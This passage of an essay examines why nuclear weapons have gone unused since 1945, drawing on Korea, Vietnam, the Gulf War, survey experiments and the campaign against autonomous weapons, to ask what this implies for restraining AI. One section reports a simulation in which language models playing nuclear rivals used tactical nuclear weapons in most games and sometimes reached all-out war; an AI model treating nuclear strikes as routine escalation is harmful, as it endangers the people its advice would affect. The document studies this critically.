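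The shortage of targets was less clear than the Joint Chiefs suggested. In March 1951 researchers from Johns Hopkins University told General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander, that Korea offered many large targets but that his forces were badly prepared to hit them. Tannenwald notes that officials who wanted to use the bomb were more likely to find targets than those who opposed it. She also traces the lack of preparation partly to President Truman's earlier reluctance to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. If she is right, the emerging norm caused some of the military obstacles, although the small stockpile was a real constraint.

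Records show concern about reputation from the start. In November 1950 a State Department official warned that atomic bombing would affect world opinion differently from conventional bombing, even if the military results were identical. Later that month Truman accidentally gave reporters the impression that he was considering using the bomb, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. American diplomats reported complaints from developing countries that the United States would use atomic weapons on Asians but not on Europeans.

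Truman had moral objections too, but they were mixed with fear of a wider war. He later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people, and that he could not give the order for a third world war.

Eisenhower's first months in office are a better test, because he had more than a thousand bombs and few scruples about them. He proposed the Kaesong area as a good target. His military advisers doubted that atomic weapons would be much use inside Korea but thought they would be highly advantageous outside it. In March 1953 Dulles told the National Security Council that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". Yet in May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the truce talks broke down. China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later.

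Nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan. Tannenwald argues that the taboo prevented casual use of the bomb and allowed time for events to take another course. That seems fair, but it means that the norm only delayed the bomb's use, and that avoiding it altogether depended on China's timing.

### Vietnam

Vietnam is stronger evidence for a norm, because the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and accepted defeat without using one. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation played very little part in the decision. The United States could have attacked ports, bridges, railways and airfields with nuclear weapons, and Bundy thought that doing so might have killed fewer people than the war did.

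Fear of a wider war contributed to American restraint in Vietnam. Civilian officials worried that using nuclear weapons in North Vietnam would bring in China, and that fighting China might require using more of them. The Joint Chiefs thought this risk much smaller. *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz 2024) quotes a 1966 study in which government-sponsored scientists concluded that the weapons would give the United States no decisive military advantage. They also predicted an "extremely unfavorable" effect on world opinion and on allies. Low military usefulness therefore explains more of the restraint in Vietnam than the list of targets suggests.

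This explanation does not account for how officials talked. In September 1967 a White House aide listed seven ways to speed up the war. The last was to use small nuclear weapons to create a wasteland in part of North Vietnam, which the aide marked as "virtually unthinkable". The following March a group of elder statesmen called nuclear use unthinkable, and the notes give no sign that they had discussed it. Also in 1968, General William Westmoreland, the American commander, set up a secret group to study nuclear options for the besieged base at Khe Sanh, but Washington shut it down for fear of a leak.

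In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, described to State Department planners some hypothetical weapons in which a nuclear explosion would only propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives at the enemy. In one design the explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners rejected them all. If they had cared only about fallout or civilian deaths, some of these designs should have interested them. Cohen was an advocate describing his own failure years later, so his account may be one-sided, but it is among the best evidence that people objected to nuclear explosions as such.

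President Nixon had no such objection. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few associates planned a massive attack on North Vietnam, called Duck Hook, which may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge antiwar protests that October. He later wrote that using nuclear weapons would have caused an uproar at home and abroad and damaged American foreign policy on every front, including relations with the Soviet Union and China. Kissinger denied that the government had ever considered nuclear use in a concrete crisis, but Tannenwald thinks his denial is overstated.

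Tannenwald counts Nixon as a leader restrained by the taboo even though he did not share it, but Paul's explanation fits him just as well. In either case, his restraint depended on other people's moral opinions, because a public that saw nuclear weapons as ordinary would have had no special reason to protest their use.

### The 1991 Gulf War

Some of the usual reasons for not using nuclear weapons were weaker in the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no superpower willing to fight for it. Its troops were massed in the desert, where a small nuclear weapon might have killed few civilians. American and allied ships in the Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons. Military planners looked at some nuclear options, but a White House official said that, to the official's knowledge, nuclear use never came up at the political level. In December 1990 President George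 H. W. Bush decided that the United States would not reply with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical weapons.

A realist would answer that the coalition was going to win anyway. Tannenwald accepts this as a partial explanation, but asks why everyone assumed that conventional weapons came first. She answers that this was partly because the stigma on nuclear weapons had led the United States to develop alternatives. The growth of the Soviet arsenal was another reason to develop them, and she grants that a purely material explanation also predicts this change.

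She also concedes that the war may be a weak test of the taboo, since American forces were never in serious trouble. Nuclear weapons may have gone undiscussed because the taboo was so strong that nobody raised the subject, or equally because nobody needed them.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, Kennedy and his advisers knew that nuclear war was a real possibility if the Soviet Union refused to remove its missiles from Cuba. Tannenwald writes that by then top American officials seldom seriously discussed using nuclear weapons. A taboo would explain this, but so would fear of Soviet retaliation against American cities. Without other evidence, fear of retaliation is the simpler explanation.

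Reputation could matter even between the superpowers. According to Schwartz, Dulles said during the Eisenhower years that a nuclear response to a new Soviet blockade of Berlin "would surely cost us our allies". But during the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy's advisers gave him a four-phase plan that ended in general nuclear war.

The best evidence for luck comes from the Cuban missile crisis. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo. A crew member later recalled that the captain ordered his men to ready the torpedo and then relented. If he had gone ahead, neither a taboo among statesmen nor a balance of missiles would have been much protection.

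Crises between the United States and the Soviet Union are also limited as evidence because the two countries never fought each other directly with conventional forces, so neither had to choose between defeat by the other and using nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mueller argues that major war was already becoming obsolete among industrial countries and that nuclear weapons were irrelevant to the peace. Tannenwald rejects this, but she accepts that a general aversion to war is hard to separate from an aversion to nuclear war.

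### Leaders who considered use, and the missing hard case

Schwartz (2024), in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, argues that the historical record shows there is no nuclear taboo. Tannenwald herself defined a taboo as absolute and unthinking, yet policymakers have seriously considered using nuclear weapons many times. Schwartz adds that President Trump, in his first term, privately discussed nuclear use with advisers during the confrontation with North Korea.

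Tannenwald replies that the norm grew stronger over time. She agrees that American leaders seriously discussed using nuclear weapons in the 1950s, but finds little evidence that senior officials did so after 1962. Duck Hook, the Nixon administration's 1969 plan for escalating the Vietnam War, fits that account poorly, and so does Trump's presidency. Schwartz seems right that not every president has ruled out nuclear use without considering it.

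This is a stronger objection to the word "taboo" than to the AI argument's first premise, which requires only that a moral norm helped. Schwartz accepts that leaders' worries about foreign opinion helped at least somewhat to prevent nuclear use, and that a weaker norm exists among part of the public. However, Schwartz's surveys suggest that American leaders overestimated how harshly allied publics would react. Such a mistaken belief can still restrain a president, but only until someone corrects it.

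One could also object that no leader has yet faced a case hard enough to test the norm. Vietnam was a hard test in money, lives and humiliation, as Tannenwald says, but the United States could lose there and remain the most powerful country in the world. Even officials who hated nuclear weapons made exceptions for worse situations. General Matthew Ridgway, who took over command in Korea, called their use immoral except in retaliation or for the survival of the homeland. Dean Rusk thought he might have approved a first strike if the Soviet Union had launched a massive conventional attack on Western Europe.

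Israel in October 1973 probably came closest to such a case, because some of its leaders feared for the country's survival and its attackers had no nuclear weapons. According to an aide whose recollection the historian Avner Cohen published, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Israel's military situation soon improved, so even this case was brief.

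Scholars disagree about whether a norm with such exceptions is a taboo. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery think a taboo can yield to a rival moral claim, such as a state's survival, while Harald Müller argues that a taboo has no exceptions. The label matters less in practice than the gap in the evidence. We know that a norm can hold when a state suffers a heavy defeat, but not whether it can hold when a state is threatened with destruction.

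### Why "rational versus normative" is too coarse

Much recent research contrasts "rational" explanations, such as fear of retaliation, with "normative" ones, such as the taboo. Goddard and Larkin argue that this division hides disagreements within each group, and they consider the case of small, accurate nuclear weapons to reveal those disagreements.

If leaders hold back because nuclear war would be so destructive, then less destructive weapons make nuclear use more likely. If restraint depends on credible threats of retaliation, the same weapons may prevent use, because an enemy will find a limited threat easier to believe. Both explanations are "rational", but they make opposite predictions. The normative explanations also differ, since the taboo clearly forbids using small nuclear weapons and the rule against killing civilians may not.

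Goddard and Larkin use drones to show how a new technology can undermine a norm. Once drones made it easy to kill a chosen person from a distance, supporters of "targeted killing" described it as self-defence that spared civilians, and the older norm against assassination weakened.

The records from Korea and Vietnam also show that the division is too coarse. Truman's horror at mass killing, Nixon's fear of an uproar and the planners' rejection of Cohen's designs all count as "normative", but a new weapon would affect each differently. A cleaner bomb might have eased Truman's objection. It would have eased Nixon's fear only if the public accepted it, and the planners had rejected Cohen's designs, which were very like it.

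### What should follow a first use

The explanations also have conflicting implications for how to respond if a state does use a nuclear weapon. If fear of retaliation prevents nuclear use, the victim or its allies may need to strike back with nuclear weapons, because other governments would conclude from an unpunished attack that they could gain by using them. If a taboo prevents nuclear use, a nuclear reply would weaken the taboo further, because a second state would be treating the weapon as a legitimate way to settle the matter.

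The nuclear taboo depends on a sharp separation between nuclear weapons and all others. A second explosion would make nuclear weapons seem more normal, even if it were retaliation for the first. A defender of retaliation could point out that the taboo forbids only first use, just as some societies forbid killing and still execute murderers, but the second explosion would have this effect whatever its purpose.

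A response designed to save the taboo would rely on diplomatic isolation, economic sanctions and conventional military force, and it would have to leave the attacker plainly worse off. Paul's explanation leads to much the same advice, because a precedent discourages imitation only if the state that set it suffers for it. But sanctions and conventional bombing might not stop a second nuclear strike, and a government that had just lost a city would probably care more about stopping one than about preserving the norm.

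Bush's private decision in 1990 shows how a government can try to combine deterrence with restraint. American officials made vague nuclear threats in public, which served deterrence, although the president had already ruled out a nuclear reply to chemical attack. This approach works only until an adversary tests the threats.

### What each explanation would imply for AI

If fear of retaliation has prevented the use of nuclear weapons, the lesson for AI is to arrange mutual threats. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed such an arrangement, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in 2025. States would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence by cyberattack or, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. The proposal aims to restrain the building of superintelligence as well as its use, and it does not depend on anyone believing that superintelligence is wrong.

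Goddard and Larkin's distinction shows where a threat to bomb a rival's data centres could fail. Losing a data centre would do the rival serious harm, but bombing one in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, so the rival might not believe the threat. The state making the threat would also have to detect the project in time, whereas a nuclear attack would be obvious.

If leaders held back because nuclear weapons were rarely useful, the precedent gives little reason to expect restraint in AI. Governments and companies want AI because it is useful for many things, and its military uses are not limited to rare situations. The Gulf War suggests that a state can give up a dangerous option more easily when it has a good alternative. People who fear superintelligence might therefore look for narrower systems that provide most of the same benefits, but this would help only if those systems were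 adequate substitutes.

If luck is the main reason nuclear weapons have gone unused in war for eighty-one years, that record offers no method to copy. The sensible conclusion would be to need luck less often, through safeguards and limits on deployment.

Only the taboo and the normative part of Paul's tradition support the AI argument directly, and the cases support a fairly modest version of them. Campaigners may not have to convince the people in charge. Eisenhower and Nixon did not think nuclear use was wrong, but each believed that enough other people did to cause a serious backlash. An AI company or government might likewise avoid a system that its customers, voters or allies found repugnant.

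This kind of restraint also requires an audience that can see what leaders have done. It is weakest when leaders think their country's survival is at stake, and nobody has properly tested the nuclear norm in that situation. Advocates of racing to build superintelligence often say that national survival is at stake. A government that believed them might be willing to accept moral disgrace.

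## What surveys and simulations show about the strength of such norms

Eisenhower and Nixon held back from using nuclear weapons partly because they expected an outcry. For more than a decade, political scientists have been testing whether there would be one. They usually run survey experiments, in which they give people a mock news story about a crisis, vary one or two facts at random, and compare the answers. The results are strong evidence that ordinary people don't find nuclear use unthinkable, but much weaker evidence about presidents and prime ministers.

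### How strongly the public objects

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino gave Americans a story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria, which the United States could attack with conventional or nuclear missiles. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of working, while the conventional strike's chances differed between groups. When the two were equally likely to work, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. That rose to about 39 per cent when the conventional strike had a 70 per cent chance, and to about 51 per cent when it had a 45 per cent chance. In a version where the nuclear strike would kill 25,000 civilians, 39 per cent still backed it, according to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*.

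In the survey by Press and colleagues, four in five people avoided a nuclear strike when it offered no advantage, which shows some aversion, but many more accepted one when it improved the odds of success. Press and colleagues call the aversion weak and conclude that people's views depend mostly on military usefulness. Those who opposed the nuclear strike mainly feared setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This concern is much closer to T. V. Paul's tradition of non-use than to a taboo.

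Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino then wrote a harder case, modelled on President Truman's choice in 1945. They put it to a representative sample of Americans in 2015 and published the results in 2017. In their story, Iran has attacked the United States, which is fighting a ground war that will kill 20,000 Americans. The alternative is to bomb the city of Mashhad, deliberately killing civilians to shock the Iranian government into surrender. One group read about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people, another about a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, and a third about a conventional air strike that would kill 100,000.

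The conventional strike was the most popular option. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reported that 67 per cent preferred it to the invasion, compared with 55.6 per cent for the nuclear strike with the same death toll. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reported that almost half preferred the strike that would kill 2 million, and that 59 per cent said they would approve if the president had already chosen it. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that this was the study's most shocking finding. He called public support for sparing civilians "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

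The comparison between 67 and 55.6 per cent is the most informative about a nuclear taboo, because the two strikes kill the same number of people and differ only in the weapon. The gap of about 11 points roughly measures how much people object to nuclear weapons as such, though a majority still supports the nuclear strike.

Limiting respondents to two terrible options probably inflated support for the bomb. In another version, Sagan and Valentino added a peace deal that would leave Iran's supreme leader in place as a spiritual figure without political power. According to War on the Rocks, 41.1 per cent chose the deal. Real governments usually have more than two options, although they don't always consider them.

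These attitudes aren't limited to Americans. Dill, Sagan and Valentino surveyed Americans, Britons, French people and Israelis for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022). The Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and the British consistently the least, with the French and Americans roughly level in between. In all four countries, a majority or near-majority would support a nuclear strike if it worked better than a conventional one, and support fell as the expected number of civilian deaths rose. Lawfare reports similar results from experiments in China.

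People seem more reluctant to use nuclear weapons when the enemy can retaliate with its own. Schwartz cites work by Lauren Sukin, who found that majorities in the United States and South Korea opposed using nuclear weapons first in a war with Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had threatened to use theirs. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found Russians much more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack on NATO than of a conventional one. They surveyed Russians again after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and found opinion stable despite the Kremlin's nuclear threats, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication*. Schwartz calls these easy tests of a norm because the enemy in each could retaliate.

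Schwartz's own experiments, three in the United States and one in India, changed only the country that fired the weapon. Respondents were no harsher on an ally or partner than on their own government. They were harsher on other countries, but they were also harsher when those countries used conventional weapons. So even this added disapproval is weak evidence of a norm specific to nuclear weapons.

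### The price of a nuclear strike

The newest version of the Iran experiment measures how support changes with the number of soldiers at risk. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues surveyed 2,957 American adults online for *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), in September and October 2024, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. Most versions of the story gave the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued, ranging from 100 to 40,000. One version left the number out and stressed political tension at home instead. The nuclear strike would end the war and save all those soldiers but kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians.

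About one person in seven chose the bomb when no troop losses were mentioned. The share was above 20 per cent when the projected losses were 100 soldiers. At 40,000 soldiers, it reached 50 per cent for a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 35.9 per cent for one that would kill 2 million. The number of civilian deaths made little difference until the projected losses reached 8,000 soldiers.

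Slovic and colleagues argue that if most people held a nuclear taboo, the number of soldiers at stake should hardly matter, because people would refuse a nuclear strike whatever the number. Their data suggest that a large part of the public doesn't hold such a taboo. Yet even with 40,000 soldiers at stake, half the respondents refused the smaller strike and nearly two-thirds refused the larger. Some of them may have objected to any nuclear use, while others may have thought these particular strikes would do too much harm. The survey can't distinguish between these groups because respondents only chose between two options.

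Support was also lower than in 2015. With 20,000 soldiers at risk, fewer than half of respondents chose the strike that would kill 100,000 people, compared with 55.6 per cent in Sagan and Valentino's study. The two studies recruited people differently, so the lower support does not show that the norm has grown stronger.

Slovic and colleagues also asked about eight attitudes that they treat as signs of a punitive outlook, such as support for the death penalty and belief in Hell. People who held at least five of them were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as people who held one or none. These attitudes accounted for most of the difference between the parties. Overall, 43.5 per cent of Republicans and 20.6 per cent of Democrats chose the smaller strike, but among the most punitive members of each party, about 47 per cent did. These respondents may have seen the strike as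 a deserved punishment as well as a way to save soldiers. Moral feeling can lead people to support using nuclear weapons, so campaigners who hope to rely on it against a technology can't assume that it will always help them.

Near the end of the survey, all respondents saw both strikes together. Among those who had first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million, total support for using the bomb rose when they also saw the smaller strike. Some people who had refused the larger strike therefore accepted the smaller one. Among those who had started with the smaller strike, total support barely changed, from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent. A president whose advisers present both a large and a small nuclear option could respond the same way, although nobody has tested this.

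### Breaking a rule and having none

The public looks far more restrained in other surveys. Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024) reported on a survey of 1,500 Americans, half of them serving military personnel or veterans. According to UMass Amherst, which houses the lab, 83 per cent of each group said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated civilian area.

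This is hard to reconcile with the roughly 60 per cent who approved of destroying Mashhad. If both figures described the same people, at least two in five would approve of a strike that they thought should be illegal. The surveys had different samples and were years apart, so this calculation is only illustrative. But people could hold both views, since they often endorse a rule in general and drop it when a scenario gives them a strong enough reason.

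Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran scenario to see how much the answers depended on how the question was asked. According to an article reprinted in Iran Daily, support dropped sharply after even slight changes of format, especially when respondents first had to consider the ethics or legality of targeting civilians. Carpenter and Montgomery argue that these issues would certainly come up in a real crisis. Schwartz lists other things that lower support, including opposition from political leaders and information about environmental damage, but notes that none of these studies found anything like absolute refusal.

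In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino recall that they had called for research on ways to blunt the instincts they found. So the two sides disagree less about the data than about which survey is more like a real war. A war in which nobody mentions the law or the victims seems unlikely, but so does one in which a president's supporters make no case for the strike. The public seems to have a norm that some people can activate and others can override. This norm is much weaker than a taboo, though campaigners could still use it.

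### From the public to its leaders

Tannenwald's theory is mainly about the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the theory, public opinion is one of three restraints on them, along with their own consciences and opinion abroad, so a hawkish public would weaken only one restraint.

These experiments also have a more basic problem as tests of a taboo, because every version begins with a nuclear strike already under consideration. In the Iran study, the Joint Chiefs of Staff present it to the president. But much of the historical evidence for a taboo consists of options that never reached that stage, such as Samuel Cohen's designs in 1965. A survey can't detect this kind of restraint because it has to name the option to ask about it.

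Respondents also bear no responsibility for their answers. Nobody dies if they choose the bomb, and they don't have to answer to allied governments. The approval questions are even weaker evidence of what a leader would do, because they ask people to judge a decision the president has already made, and many people support their president at the start of a war. The surveys therefore probably overstate how readily a leader would order a strike. They are better evidence of how much trouble the leader would face afterwards, and they suggest alarmingly little.

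Experiments with officials are rare. *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2025) describes one involving members of the British parliament and government employees in Britain and the United States. When respondents learned that the public supported a nuclear strike on an opponent without nuclear weapons, they became significantly more willing to endorse it. Public support also affected whether they thought national leaders would order the strike.

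Even here, endorsing a strike in a survey is very different from ordering one. Still, the result suggests that a poll favouring nuclear use could weaken the kind of restraint that Eisenhower and Nixon described. Political leaders also influence the public, since their statements against nuclear use reduce support for it. A norm maintained this way depends on leaders and the public each believing that the other still objects to nuclear use.

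### Opinion on autonomous weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have long said that the public finds them repugnant. Carpenter tested the claim in a 2013 survey and found that most Americans opposed the weapons, including most military personnel. Those who weren't sure tended to favour caution.

In 2016 Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, repeated a version of Carpenter's question with added conditions. Support for using the weapons rose among respondents who were told that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Fear that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons also made people more willing to develop them. Horowitz concluded that opposition depended on context. This suggests that norms against building weapons may be especially weak, because a government would cite a rival's programme to justify starting its own.

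In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), published on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that the added conditions made the study "biased in favor of killer robots". Horowitz rejected the charge on the same blog in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). He also pointed out that a question about autonomous weapons mixes two attitudes, since someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too. This is a fair criticism of the simpler polls, but Carpenter's objection also has merit. Conditions that give only reasons in favour can show that opinion moves in one direction, but not where it would settle after a full debate.

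Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tried to isolate the effect of autonomy in *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022). They described to Americans a military strike that killed civilians, and varied how much the weapon did without human control. They measured whether people approved of the strike, how ethical they thought it was, and whom they blamed for the deaths, as Peace Research Center Prague's *Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments* explains. Respondents found the strike less acceptable and less ethical when the weapon was more autonomous, but they did not blame the human commanders and operators any less. People evidently object to something about autonomy, even when the outcome is the same.

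The three researchers' next experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), tested whether three of the critics' arguments explain the public's dislike of these weapons. Critics argue that machines will make mistakes, that no one will be responsible for them, and that it is undignified for a person to die by a machine's decision. Only the first argument had much effect. Respondents initially disliked the weapons but quickly came to favour them when told that the machine was less likely than a human operator to misidentify its target, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!*.

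This is discouraging for anyone hoping for a taboo. An objection based on accidents disappears once engineers reduce the accidents, or once a government persuades people that they have. Dignity would remain an objection after any improvement in accuracy, but it had the least effect on respondents. They may already have taken dignity into account, so that a reminder added nothing, but in that case many of them set it aside as soon as they heard about accuracy.

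A more recent experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann covered Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. Peace Research Center Prague summarises it in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target shifted opinion in much the same way in all four countries. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than the others.

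So opposition to autonomous weapons depends a good deal on how well they work and whether rivals are building them, but apparently not on who the enemy is. It looks more like a default that people hold until they hear an argument than a moral refusal. In 2013, the public was also judging weapons it knew mostly from films. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, May 2026), which reports a survey on military AI in nine countries, describes such systems, from attack drones to software that helps select targets, as a fixture of modern conflict. A campaign that begins now has to change opinion about weapons already in use.

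### Language models in a nuclear crisis

A norm that restrains people might not restrain the AI systems that may advise them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed superpowers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

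On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear exchange. The models saw them only as verbal descriptions, without numbers or a ranking. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

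At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models differed in how far they went, as these shares of each model's games show:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
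| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour most with the circumstances. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident worsened an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

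Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did not stop the language models from escalating. They treated using a battlefield nuclear weapon as just another step in escalation, even though language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including decades of condemnation of nuclear weapons. This suggests that reading about the taboo is not enough to pass it on.

The models did mostly stop at the line between limited and total nuclear war. Only one deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. The human taboo draws the line earlier, between conventional weapons and nuclear weapons of any size. GPT-5.2 justified one nuclear attack as "strictly limited to military targets", so the older rule against killing civilians helped make a nuclear strike sound responsible.

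The experiment is weak evidence about human leaders. The models were playing a game that one side had to win, and they had no cities to lose or voters to face. The game offered nuclear options every turn, so, like the surveys, it did not test whether people would raise them in the first place. The models may also have been imitating the strategists and war games in their training data rather than the politicians who turned such plans down. Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

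The 21 games also don't establish how these models would behave with different instructions, and Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the other details. But the result shows that a system trained on the writings of people who hold a taboo can lack it. Defence ministries are already exploring AI for crisis planning. An official who asked such a system for options might find a tactical nuclear strike among them, and so have to consider something the White House apparently never discussed in 1991.

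## The proposal for a taboo on autonomous weapons

Before 2023, scholars applied the nuclear taboo more fully to autonomous weapons than to any other AI case. Loke (2018) worked out the comparison in *Beyond the Ban*, an undergraduate dissertation at the University of Cambridge. Autonomous weapons are also the easiest AI case to check, because armies use them on an enemy, as they once used nuclear weapons, and campaigners and diplomats have argued about a ban for more than a decade.

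### What the campaign asked for

A group of researchers founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, and in April 2013 it and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. *When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) reports that almost two hundred organisations eventually joined. The campaign originally demanded a ban on the "development, production, and use" of fully autonomous weapons.

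The ban that Human Rights Watch proposed went much further than the nuclear taboo, which lets states build and keep the weapons. States would also adopt it before anyone had fielded autonomous weapons. But the ban was modest in scope. Human Rights Watch objected only to machines that could select and fire on targets by themselves, and did not oppose other military uses of AI, such as navigation.

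The campaign's central argument was that it is immoral for a machine to decide to kill a person. It also made legal arguments. The laws of war require soldiers to tell civilians from fighters, and to call off an attack if the harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. In 2013, 272 experts from 37 countries signed a statement doubting that robots could meet these requirements. Campaigners also pointed to a gap in responsibility, since nobody can punish a machine, and a commander who could not have foreseen what it would do may not be guilty of anything.

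Some of the reasons for a taboo concerned war in general. If a few states built autonomous weapons, others might feel compelled to follow. Pakistan said at the UN talks in 2018 that governments would go to war more readily if they could send machines instead of troops.

The United States and Britain opposed a preventive ban at the same talks, arguing that autonomy might protect civilians. In the best-known version of this argument, the roboticist Ronald Arkin had said that a machine feels no anger and, because it need not put its own survival first, can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. Charli Carpenter replied that a robot without rage would also lack the empathy and conscience that stop some soldiers from committing atrocities.

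Loke answered the point about civilians with a rough calculation. About 90,000 people died in battle in 2016. If a tenth of those deaths involved forces that try to obey the laws of war, and autonomous weapons halved them, the weapons would save 4,500 lives. If the weapons also spread to everyone else and made the remaining wars 10 per cent deadlier, they would cause 8,100 more deaths. A war between great powers could kill 7.5 million people a year in battle, as the Second World War did, so raising the chance of such a war by one percentage point would add an expected 75,000 deaths.

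The inputs are guesses, as Loke acknowledges, and other guesses would reverse the result. But the calculation explains why someone might want a taboo even on autonomous weapons that worked well. A rule against inaccurate weapons would stop applying once engineers made them accurate, yet Loke's main worries, arms races and accidental escalation between major powers, would remain.

### How autonomous weapons compare with weapons already restricted

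Loke proposed a treaty with a narrow definition of the banned weapons, professional and legal duties for the people who develop military AI, and a taboo to strengthen both. Loke remarked that the literature contained little discussion of such a taboo and even less about how to create one. Loke used "taboo" loosely, to cover both Tannenwald's taboo and T. V. Paul's weaker tradition of non-use. Loke also wanted the prohibition to cover development as well as use.

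To estimate how hard this would be, Loke rated five kinds of weapon on three features: how much armies want the weapon (*military value*), how far the technology also has civilian uses (*dual use*), and how hard it is for outsiders to confirm that someone has deployed the weapon.

| Weapon | Military value | Dual use | Difficulty of establishing deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | High | High | Moderate |
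| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Low |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Moderate | High | Low |
| Landmines | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Moderate to high | Low |

As evidence of military value, Loke cited an American research programme that envisaged soldiers using swarms of 250 or more small drones. To show dual use, Loke compared spending on research and development for autonomy in 2016, when the aerospace and defence industries spent about $30 billion, carmakers $95 billion and the information and communications sector $200 billion. As an example of deployment, Loke described an attack in Nagorno-Karabakh in which an Israeli-made Harop, a drone that destroys itself on its target, hit a bus and killed seven people. The Harop can attack autonomously, and it was difficult to establish whether a human operator had directed it.

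Autonomous weapons are the only weapons in the table that combine high military value, ingredients common in civilian industry, and use that is hard to detect. Nuclear weapons share only the first feature, and chemical and biological weapons share only the second. These precedents suggest that states can hold back from using a very valuable weapon and can restrict a dual-use one, but none shows that states can restrain a weapon with all three features.

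The ratings are Loke's own judgements, made without a scoring method, and the table leaves out at least one feature that mattered for nuclear weapons, which is how hard they were to make. Because of that difficulty, few governments had them while the taboo was forming. Loke raises this later in the dissertation, and it makes the comparison look weaker, because small drones are cheap and much of the software that could make them autonomous is freely available.

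### Three pathways to a taboo

Loke drew on Tannenwald and Paul for three pathways by which the nuclear taboo formed: civil society, power politics and categorisation. Loke then looked for signs of each in the case of autonomous weapons.

Support from civil society was the easiest to find. By April 2018 the campaign had 64 member organisations, 12 of which had sent delegations to the UN talks. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with risks from advanced technology, organised an open letter calling for a ban, and some 3,900 AI and robotics researchers signed it.

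Signing a letter takes little effort, though. Better evidence of stigma appears in Loke's discussion of researchers' duties elsewhere in the dissertation. In 2018 more than 50 academics announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that planned to develop military AI with an arms company. They called it off after the university promised not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. About 3,100 Google employees protested against the company's work on software that analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let that contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. Stigma had changed what both institutions were willing to say and do, although Google withdrew its pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

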